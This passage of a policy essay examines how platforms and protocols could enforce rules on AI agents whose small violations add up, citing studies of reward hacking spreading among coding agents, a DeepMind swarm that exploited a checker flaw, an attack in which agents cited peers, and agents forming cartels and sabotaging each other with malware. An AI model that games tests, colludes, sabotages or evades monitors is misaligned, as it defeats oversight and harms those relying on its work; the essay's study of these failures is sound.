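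One reply is to let deployers opt out of the ambient penalty by accepting an audit. Segerson (2022) notes that some environmental policies already let firms avoid the consequences of a group's failure through their own efforts. A deployer could open its logs to an auditor and pay only for its own violations. A random audit takes little work, so an honest deployer facing a €2,000 bill would probably agree. If 90 of the 100 deployers opted out and the other ten had committed nearly all the violations, the ambient penalty would fall on the deployers it was meant for.

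The opt-out weakens the objection considerably, but a doctor or lawyer whose agent handles confidential files may have good reasons to refuse an audit, and would then be penalized for other people's violations. Audits that report only a violation rate, without revealing the records, would reduce this problem.

Insurance is a less convincing answer. It works best when only a few customers suffer a loss at a time, but an ambient penalty applies to every member of the group at once, so an insurer would have to cover many unrelated groups to spread the risk. A deployer with full cover also has no reason to prevent violations, unless the insurer raises the premium when the deployer's agents misbehave. To do that, the insurer would have to inspect the agents, so the deployer would face an audit anyway.

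Members might also watch each other, since each pays for the others' violations, but this depends on how much they know about one another. Spraggon (2007) contrasts dairy farmers, who often know a good deal about each other, with mixed groups of farms, factories and towns. People who run booking assistants know almost nothing about each other's agents and have no right to inspect them. Developers, however, can usually buy access to a rival's model and test it. If a fault in that model causes 1,000 untraced violations a month, it costs each of the other four developers €2,000 a month, which would pay for a good deal of testing.

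## Do violations spread between agents, and can agents police one another?

Agents that can see one another's work could report violations or copy them. Researchers tested both possibilities in the autumn of 2026, mostly with reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

### Experiments on copying

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Every agent got a programming problem with automatic tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that test. The instructions forbade this.

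Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code, with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The first cheats in these teams came from the agents themselves, so a problem that tempted one agent may also have tempted its teammates. A later experiment removed that doubt by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

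| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Luna's 44% cheating rate probably comes from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence only described how the check worked, but lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

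Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But these figures come from a single programming problem, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

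In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller average effect on similar problems. They put 1,260 agents in teams of three and added a scripted teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% when the teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone does it, and 55.7% when the teammate said it had reported the problem honestly.

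The seven models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did, so a teammate could hardly change their behaviour. Most of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated before the teammate spoke, and none of them read its message. DeepSeek V4 Pro was easy to sway in both directions. It cheated 78% of the time beside a silent teammate, 98% beside a cheating one and 45% beside an honest one.

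### Permission and method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, because it shows what the system tolerates. It may also show them how to cheat, since agents that could not pass the tests now have working code to copy.

The evidence that apparent permission matters comes from experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only what the record said about it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised an agent, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That most agents still copied the cheat suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway.

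The scripted teammate in Ozer and colleagues' experiment named the trick but showed no code, and every agent had a different problem, so the teammate probably influenced DeepSeek mainly by making cheating seem permitted. Among agents that cheated, 14% excused it as normal practice after the teammate had called it that, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. Some described cheating as a norm of the team they had just joined.

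If agents copy a cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, reversing that acceptance quickly and publicly should stop most of the copying. If they copy it because it shows them a method, an enforcer also has to hide the cheat from other agents, and Vaid did not test whether that works.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Vaid's results. The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and about 80% of its agents ran on one model. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could never be accepted, which made cheating unusually tempting.

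### When copying dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat spreads and when it disappears. Suppose each agent studies *k* accepted pieces of work before it submits its own, and a small share *x* of accepted work consists of cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about *k* × *x*. Let *θ* be the chance that an agent which sees one cheat submits a successful cheat itself, and *u* the chance that an agent which sees none gets its work accepted. The share of cheats in the next round is roughly

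(*k* × *θ* ÷ *u*) × *x*

Cheating spreads if *k* × *θ* is greater than *u*, and otherwise dies out. Here *k* is the number of pieces of work an agent studies, *θ* is its chance of copying a cheat, and *u* is the share of ordinary attempts that succeed. If *k* is 5 and *θ* is 10%, the share of cheats doubles each round when *u* is 25%. When *u* is 80%, the share falls by more than a third each round, because honest work crowds out the cheats.

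In Vaid's problems, *u* was close to zero, so conditions were nearly ideal for violations to spread. Most small violations by deployed agents happen under different conditions. For example, a crawler that respects a rate limit still gets its pages, only later. If the permitted route is fast enough for most tasks, agents will rarely need to imitate those that evade the limit.

Hu and colleagues trained two small models to cheat, then showed their code to 14 other models. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions after seeing code from one of the two, depending on the number of examples. GPT-5.5 cheated less than 1% of the time. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the error messages, it then cheated in 15% of those cases after seeing three examples and 25% after ten. Vaid found Claude to be the most honest model, so neither study gives a dependable ranking. A deployer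 would have to test a model in the setting where it will work, including what it does after a failure.

### A hundred agents and a shared library

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating. They gave 71 problems in formal mathematics to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library where the system added every proof it accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and that the system would detect and reject any attempt.

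The agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and within about 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Nine agents dismissed the rule and used the flaw, and five more used it after first refusing. Sixty-two never noticed the cheating. The other 24 objected, so most of the agents that noticed opposed it, but the 14 that cheated were enough to use up the problems. All 100 agents ran on the same model, so copies of one model can react very differently to the same chance to cheat.

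The threat in the instructions failed because agents could see that it wasn't being carried out. After seeing others cheat without consequence, one agent wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". The contest rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that had cheated with almost no effort.

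The objectors examined suspicious proofs, warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs to the checker. But they could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty (Kumari 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. One agent refused to work until somebody restored the integrity of the contest, and another quit, so fewer honest agents competed for the remaining problems.

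Vaid's experiments suggest that the warnings also came too late. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did when the record labelled it as accepted. More warnings also helped. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In the networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated with warnings and 30% without. Placement mattered too, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. A system that accepts work before considering objections therefore wastes most of what its honest agents could contribute.

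The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. That rules out a fluke, but we can't infer from it how often agents would cheat if they used another model or weren't racing for each problem.

### Peer influence in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence from outside a planned experiment. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI researchers presented in August. The agent justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it".

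Anderson warns that the strength of this influence is unclear. Agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have gathered agents that were inclined to misbehave and given them an excuse. Criminologists have the same difficulty studying teenagers, because teenagers choose their friends. Ozer and colleagues avoided it by assigning teammates at random, but nobody assigned peers to the agents in the attack. Written reasoning can also omit what caused a decision, so although the quoted agent cited its peers, we cannot tell whether it would have stopped without them.

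### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers treat the shared library as a commons and draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Such communities often keep these resources from ruin without a central authority. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom reports that simply letting people talk reduces overuse in experiments, contrary to what game theory predicts.

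From the communities that lasted, she drew eight principles. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* and *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) set them out. Applied to agents that share a library or a database, they would require roughly the following:

| Ostrom's principle | What it would require among agents |
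|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of who may use the resource and who runs each agent |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | Heavier users pay or contribute more |
| Users help to make the rules | Deployers can propose changes to limits that don't suit their work |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Somebody checks the work and reads complaints |
| Graduated sanctions | Small penalties that rise with repetition and gravity |
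| Quick, cheap dispute resolution | A way to challenge a violation or a penalty before others copy it |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments and platforms let groups keep their own rules |
| Several layers for large systems | Small groups settle their own cases and pass up only the hard ones |

Graduated sanctions would have suited the DeepMind agents better than the threat they received. Under the instructions, any cheat would earn zero credit, but the system gave full credit. A mild, consistent penalty would have been much harder to dismiss as a bluff. For example, the system could have deleted an agent's first false proof and reopened the problem, then suspended the agent for ten minutes after a second one. That suspension would have lasted more than a third of the time the cheating took to spread through the problems.

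News of a penalty can also raise compliance among agents that were not penalized. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested this by telling some purchasing agents that a peer company had paid a fine. With weak enforcement, this raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models. An enforcer that already punishes some violators could therefore raise compliance considerably by announcing the penalties, at least where agents or their deployers read the announcements.

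Many agents start each task with no memory of the last one, so they can't remember a warning as Ostrom's fishermen do. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson 2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents write together, therefore makes the system enforce every sanction. The penalties rise from a warning to a limit on how fast an agent may act, then to suspension and a ban. At the higher levels the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can remember the sanction and repair the agent. An agent that makes random errors goes into a time-limited quarantine first, because it is more likely to be broken than dishonest.

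If 10,000 copies of a model each break a rule once, a system that counts offences per agent issues 10,000 first warnings and never escalates, a problem villages seldom face. The system has to count offences by deployer or, when the same violation appears across many deployers, by model.

Johnson's design sends disputed items to new reviewers who took no part in the original decision. An agent whose complaint succeeds gains reputation, which gives its votes more weight, and one that files a frivolous complaint loses some. The sizes of these gains and losses strongly affect how readily agents complain. If a successful complaint earns one point and a rejected one loses three, an agent that cares about its points will complain only when it is more than 75% sure of winning. That discourages harassment, but it also keeps honest agents from raising reasonable doubts that are hard to prove.

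Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven behavioural types but did not test the sanctions or the limits on disputes. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents, as a hypothesis, another design based on Ostrom's principles, in which a human or an agreed procedure determines what enters a shared memory. Ostrom's evidence comes from people who depend on a resource for years. A fisherman who reports an illegal net protects his own catch, but an agent that finishes its task in ten minutes has no such stake. Anthropic also finds that agents currently struggle to treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers.

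### False accusations, collusion and shared blind spots

If agents don't gain from reporting violations, their willingness to report depends mainly on how developers trained them. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the Claude agents told the user about a teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their reports, while the other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat raised the overall figure only from 29% to 31%, a difference that could easily be chance. A group of agents may therefore report no violations simply because its models don't tend to report them.

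More reporting also brings more false accusations. Hu and colleagues had separate agents review code before it went out. The reviewers blocked most cheats, but even the best one rejected some genuine solutions. As in random audits, even a low error rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are cheats, a reviewer that catches 90% of cheats and flags 2% of honest work will report nine cheats and about 20 honest submissions.

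Requiring a second reviewer to agree would solve this if the two made mistakes independently. They would then both flag about eight cheats and, on average, fewer than one honest submission. But if both reviewers run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the 20 innocent agents remain accused. Johnson notes this problem but does not require reviewers to run on different models. Some accusations will also be dishonest. Agents in an earlier experiment filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In laboratory games, several models punished the most generous players.

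A reviewer can catch cheating by agents that run on the same model as it does. In Vaid's experiment, such a reviewer rejected 171 of the agents' 172 cheats. Reviewers do better when they judge the work without seeing other verdicts on it. Most of the reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. In Johnson's simulation, hiding the votes until everyone had voted improved the accuracy of decisions by about eight percentage points, more than any other part of the design.

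Agents may also cooperate too well to police one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to their peers in the Hugging Face attack. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. Competition does not reliably prevent collusion either. In a simulated business contest, Claude agents lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. This protects against failures shared by every copy of a model, though monitors may still learn to collude if their training rewards it.

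Clark reports that the DeepMind researchers argue against stopping agents from communicating, because the channels that carried the cheat also let the objectors find it and warn others. They want channels that humans and other agents can audit. However, labelling a channel as monitored may not deter violations. Ozer and colleagues told agents not to discuss their tasks, and those that expected an auditor to read the chat broke this rule 6.3% of the time, against 3.2% for the rest. Many of their messages pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so the agents may have treated the auditor as somebody to complain to.

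Letting agents punish one another is riskier than letting them report violations. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents with slightly different goals to work on the same code. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. An agent that believes it is enforcing a rule could attack an innocent agent in the same way. It is therefore safer to let agents report violations and briefly pause disputed items while a person or a separate system decides on penalties. Pausing matters most because a warning works much better before the system accepts a cheating submission, and a mistaken pause delays a submission by only a few minutes.

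## What can platforms and protocols enforce directly?

A website or marketplace can refuse, delay or charge for a request as it arrives, without waiting for someone to report a violation. Software can do this for far less than the $80 an investigation might cost. The main designs differ in what the software has to observe.

| Design | Who runs it | What it must observe | Response to a small violation | Status |
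|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | The agent's operator signs, and the site checks | A signature on each request | None by itself, but the site can limit or block one operator | In use; draft standard |
| Rate limits | The site | Requests per account or operator | Refuses or delays the excess | In common use |
| Charges per act | The site or a payment service | The number of acts and who pays for them | Charges for every act, lawful or not | On trial for crawlers |
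| Deposits | A marketplace or booking platform | Proof of the violation | Keeps the deposit | Proposed for agents |
| Reputation | A platform | One identity's past conduct | Lowers a score and removes privileges | In use for web traffic; proposed for agent markets |
| Gated access | A certifier and a marketplace | Test results | Moves the agent to a lower tier | Proposed |

### Identifiers and signed requests

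Websites usually identify a visiting program by the name it gives or by its network address. Any program can give a false name, and the address of a rented cloud server may reveal only who owns the server.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing agents' requests. An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can then count, limit or block all signed requests that include that address, even if they come from thousands of servers.

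A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key listed at the address, but not who the operator is or whether the agent is harmless. If the signature covers only the website's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while the security company Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. If a thief copies the secret key, the operator can remove the matching public key, but websites may accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their stored copies.

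Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so it does not stop an operator from abandoning a blocked address and setting up another. The protocol would have helped the German wiki only if OpenAI had made its research agents sign their requests. A developer can ensure this by sending all its agents' traffic through a gateway that adds the signature.

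On 1 September 2026, Meunier and Major's text was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Companies have already begun to use signatures. The security vendor CHEQ reports that Google began signing its crawlers' requests in June 2026, that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and that Shopify gives authenticated bots higher rate limits. Akamai, which checks signatures for its customers' websites, lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), would have operators publish their agents' purpose and expected request rate. A site could then easily notice when an operator that declared 100 requests an hour sent 10,000.

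Meunier and Major advise against signing keys that represent individual people, since sites could use them for tracking. A booking assistant with a million users would therefore probably sign its requests with its company's key. A restaurant platform could limit the company's total bookings, but it couldn't tell from the signature which diner held ten tables. A company-wide limit is enough when the company can fix the behavior in every copy of its assistant. If only a few thousand users cause the trouble, blocking the company's key also shuts out the rest of the million.

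More detailed identifiers would allow a narrower response. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an act to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers with the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which let it stop one program without stopping the rest. A platform could likewise suspend only the session that holds ten tables.

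*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also explains why such identifiers are hard to require. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any agent without one, but an open website also serves ordinary programs, which don't have identifiers. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target a particular agent and its user.

Sites may be able to address correlated behaviour without identifying individual agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release share a model hash, a short code computed from the model's files, so the hash cannot tell them apart. But if a site finds that 5% of requests from one release break a rule, compared with 0.1% from the others, it can report this to the developer without knowing who the users are. The agents would have to report their hashes honestly. Even a genuine identity doesn't prove that a model is acting, because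 an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes.

In a November 2025 update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. Adoption has grown since then, but that alone does not show that signatures reduce violations.

### Rate limits and charges per act

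A site can enforce a rate limit just by counting requests. It doesn't have to decide whether a request did any harm, and it can refuse the 101st request in an hour without punishing anyone for the first 100. But operators can get around the limit by spreading their traffic over many accounts. If each account may send 100 requests an hour, an operator can send 10,000 by using 100 accounts. If an operator signs its requests, the site can apply one limit across all its accounts.

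A charge per act avoids this weakness, since the bill is the same whether one account or a hundred sent the requests. A charge of €0.001 is nothing to an ordinary user, but it adds up to €1,000 for a million acts:

| Acts | Total charge at €0.001 per act |
|---|---|
| 50 bookings by one diner's assistant in a year | €0.05 |
| 16,500 scans of the UN site | €16.50 |
| 144,000 requests by the steakhouse agent in 30 days | €144 |
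| 1 million requests by one operator | €1,000 |
| 9 million spare tables held by a million diners | €9,000, or less than a cent per diner |

The steakhouse agent's owner would probably have noticed a bill of €144, but €16.50 would hardly have stopped whoever ran the UN scans. The last row shows the main limit of small charges. Each diner pays less than a cent for a choice of tables worth several euros to him, so he keeps holding them. A tiny charge discourages acts that are worth almost nothing each, such as blind guesses at a site's hidden pages. When many deployers each gain more than the tiny charge from a few acts, the charge has to be closer to the harm each act does.

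A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an act does to others. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply the idea to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Under their scheme, software would compare each new entry with the existing ones and set a fee, which would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for one that is new and verifiable. An invented fact would also look new, so somebody has to check that entries are true. Tomašev and colleagues add that duplicates are sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own measure of value.

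They also suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. The taxes would target agents that haggle by brute force, poll a service constantly or probe it for weaknesses. They concede that such taxes have risks and drawbacks.

The nearest working example is Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service, which lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access. It opened as a trial on 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), a company that sells crawling services. Cloudflare must recognise a crawler to bill it, which gives the crawler's operator a reason to hide it, and a site that is free for people cannot easily charge a crawler that passes for a person. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for consent and payment, cites a post in which Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' instructions.

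### Deposits

A deposit works well when the violation is obvious without an investigation. Suppose a booking platform takes $10 for each table and returns it when the guest arrives or cancels a day in advance. A diner who holds ten tables until dinner and uses one loses $90 for keeping his options open, which was worth $5 to him. The restaurant can see the empty tables, so nobody has to establish whether he used an agent. The platform could apply the rule to every restaurant in town, so no restaurant would lose customers to a neighbour that asks for no deposit.

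Most violations are harder to detect. If only one in 1,000 evasions of a rate limit is detected, a $50 deposit deters no better than a $50 fine, because either costs the deployer an average of 5 cents per evasion. But the enforcer already holds the deposit, so the deployer cannot avoid paying by running its agents through a company with no assets. The enforcer must also hold the deposit long enough for violations to be discovered. Agents began posting on the German wiki in May 2026, and the public learned of it in September, so a deposit held for only 30 days would already have been returned.

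Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits for agents that take on high-consequence tasks. A program would hold the money and release it to the victim, or to an insurance pool, if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Victims would have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they received the deposit, but might get nothing if it went to the pool. Honest deployers would also lose their deposits if the overseer wrongly found against their agents.

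Large deposits can exclude people who would never break a rule. A company with 1,000 agents and a $50 deposit on each has $50,000 tied up, which at 5% interest costs it $2,500 a year. The company can probably borrow the money, but a student with a useful agent and no savings may not be able to. Tomašev and colleagues limit deposits to high-consequence tasks, which spares small users but doesn't cover most of the violations that are harmful only when added together.

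### Reputation and cheap new identities

A reputation system raises or lowers an agent's score based on its past conduct, and a platform can give agents with low scores less access. A single small violation then lowers the agent's score slightly, without a hearing or a fine.

The score deters violations only if the agent cannot easily start again under a new identity. An operator that loses an identity has to pay for a new one and accept the limits on newcomers. Suppose established accounts may send 1,000 requests a day, newcomers may send 100 a day for their first 30 days, and each request is worth a tenth of a cent. An operator that loses its account and opens another forgoes 27,000 requests, worth $27. If one violation in 1,000 leads to the loss of an account, the expected loss per violation is 2.7 cents, so the threat deters only violations worth less than that. Tighter limits would deter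 more violations, but they would also increase the loss to honest newcomers, who already forgo the same $27.

AI agents make this old problem worse because copying or modifying them costs almost nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a platform sanctions "Model A", and the developer changes 1% of its parameters and deploys "Model A.1" with a clean record. There is no agreed standard for how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

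Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent, including agents that other agents create, to its owner's verified legal identity before it may trade. The owner's record would then survive any change of model. That record also has to improve when the model does, or a developer gains little from fixing its agents.

An open website cannot impose such a rule on the rest of the internet. Web Bot Auth has no mechanism for sites to share their assessments of an agent, so an operator's bad reputation on one site may be unknown to the next. Security companies that protect many sites can combine data from all of them, which makes reputation more useful and gives those companies more power.

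Agents can also learn to look trustworthy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents deceived others during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest agents. Ruan blames the lack of institutions to punish deception. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and promotes a system from Ruan's own foundation, so the figures are weak evidence about real markets.

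### Access that widens with tested reliability

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that an agent earn access by passing tests before it acts. The results would place it in a tier that determines how much it may spend and whether it may sign contracts or create other agents. One test measures whether the agent keeps to its constraints when its instructions get shorter, another whether it can be led to accept invented facts, and a third how it responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas.

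The agent's tier is the lowest that any of its three scores allows. If tiers 1, 2 and 3 require scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.6 gets tier 1. To take on a delegated task, an agent must hold the tier that the task requires, even if the delegating agent already holds it. The delegating agent remains liable for violations.

Certificates lose value with age because the system multiplies each score by exp(−*λt*) after *t* days, where *λ* sets the speed of the decline. If *λ* is 0.01, an agent that scored 0.75 falls below 0.7 after about a week and must take the tests again to keep tier 2. At that rate, a score loses 26% of its original value in the first 30 days and another 19% in the next 30, so the decline slows over time, although Baxi says that it starts slowly and accelerates. Random audits would catch agents that get worse between tests, and any change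 to the model would cancel its certificate.

The design limits what one agent can do, so it works better against large violations than small ones. If the lowest tier allows each agent to risk €10, a million agents in that tier can still do €10 million of harm. Evading a rate limit or holding a spare table would fit easily within that budget.

Baxi also claims to prove that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows, where safety means the agents' average robustness, weighted by how much money each has at risk. A simple example contradicts this. If one agent has €100 at risk and a robustness of 0.9, and a second joins with €20 at risk and a robustness of 0.6, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

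Another proof shows that operators earn more by improving reliability than by improving capability, but it assumes that capability has no effect on earnings. Baxi acknowledges that the incentive also weakens if most available work needs only the lowest tier.

Nobody has tried the system in a market. The evidence comes from Baxi's earlier tests of language models, including one in which four of seven models passed the threshold for ethical dilemmas. In another test of nine models, the correlation between robustness and size was 0.08. Baxi concludes the two are unrelated, but with only nine models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Running all the tests is expensive, and the system accepts only tasks whose rules a machine can check, which would exclude much work.

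### The four layers of *Distributional AGI Safety*

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these designs in one framework. They worry mainly that many limited agents could together become as capable as a general intelligence before anybody notices. The measures would also apply to less capable groups of agents.

The first layer is the design of the market. Agents would trade in an enclosed environment, reach the internet through approved gateways, and need a person's permission before they affect anything outside. A registered role would determine which tools and data each agent could use. These controls can make a violation impossible instead of only discouraging it. OpenAI meant its agents to read websites without writing on them, so a gateway that allowed only read requests would probably have prevented most of the posts on the German wiki.

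The market would also have circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal. They might start by raising fees or limiting the busiest agents, and pause all non-essential activity only in an emergency. Circuit breakers can respond to harm from many agents' combined activity even when no one knows who caused it. However, they also delay honest agents, and a hostile operator could trigger a pause on purpose.

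The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. In the third, people and software watch the market for dangerous patterns and investigate failures. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so they want the levels to change and remain secret. Secrecy makes sense for an alarm that starts an investigation, but a rate limit has to be public, since a deployer cannot obey a number it doesn't know. The fourth layer is outside institutions, including liability law, technical standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, and international agreements.

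Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 20% of violations, only 0.16% get past all of them. But some of the framework's overseers and judges would be AI systems, which may share blind spots.

The framework is an untested proposal, and its enclosed market is very different from the open web, where most of the known incidents happened. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that enclosing agents also makes them less useful, because their value comes from what they can do outside the enclosure. If people had to approve every outside action, they could not keep up with millions of small ones. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that undergo them could lose business to agents that don't, unless customers paid extra for certified agents.

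### Anti-collusion measures when nobody has colluded

Idowu and colleagues examine five ways governments and markets fight collusion and propose a version of each for AI agents. Some of these measures still work when the agents have no agreement with each other, as is the case with many small violations.

| Measure | Against agents that collude | Against agents that act independently |
|---|---|---|
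| Sanctions | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion | Work if someone can attribute the violation |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Makes accomplices distrust each other | Loses its main effect |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Pay insiders to reveal the scheme | Work where someone else can see the violation |
| Monitoring and audits | Look for suspicious coordination | Work, but must look for the violation itself |
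| Market design | Hides information that colluders need | Useful when agents react to the same signal |
| Independent oversight | Separates the overseers from the operators | Works the same way |

Leniency works because conspirators can betray one another. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose each member of a scheme gains €1,000, the first to confess gives up that gain but pays no fine, and a member exposed by another is fined €5,000. A member does better to confess if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that another will.

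Diners who independently hold spare tables face no such race, because none of them knows what the others did and one diner's confession does not expose the rest. A lower penalty for self-reporting can still save the enforcer work, but each diner will weigh it against the ordinary risk of being caught. Agents that fall into a harmful pattern without any agreement may also have nothing to confess, and Idowu and colleagues note that such an agent may not represent its behaviour as collusion.

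Whistleblower rewards are more useful here because the informant need not be an accomplice, and might be an employee who knows that a company's agents ignore rate limits. Where agents share a model, one report can reveal a behavior common to all the copies, even without any agreement among them. At 5 cents each, 100,000 violations come to $5,000, and a 10% reward would be $500. Few people would risk their job for that, so protection from retaliation probably matters more than the money. But for a developer that owes $500,000 a day, the same percentage would be $50,000 a day.

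Idowu and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents that report other agents. This creates a risk of false accusations, and an operator could break a rule with one account and report it from another. The platform has to keep the reward smaller than the penalty so that the operator can't profit from this.

For sanctions, they cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which software learned to set prices for competing platforms. Without intervention, the programs reliably learned to keep prices high. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a platform charged more than the market average, and collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew. The result applies most directly to an enforcer that can change how agents learn, which a website usually cannot do. Comparing each agent with the average would also miss a violation that all agents commit equally,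 such as every diner holding ten tables, because none would be above average.

Some of the market-design measures could also reduce correlated behaviour. Platforms can delay feedback, publish only totals, give agents different information or encourage them to use different models. Shopping agents that learn of a price cut at different times, for example, cannot all switch at once. Idowu and colleagues also propose changing agents' visible names so that they can't form lasting partnerships, which conflicts with the permanent identity that a reputation system needs. A platform could do both by hiding agents' permanent identities from each other while keeping its own record of them.

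### Small deployers, gatekeepers and anonymity

Identity checks and certification have fixed costs, which are hardest on the smallest deployers. If a certificate costs €10,000, a company with a million users pays one cent per user, while a hobbyist with one agent pays the whole amount. Large developers might therefore welcome requirements that keep new competitors out.

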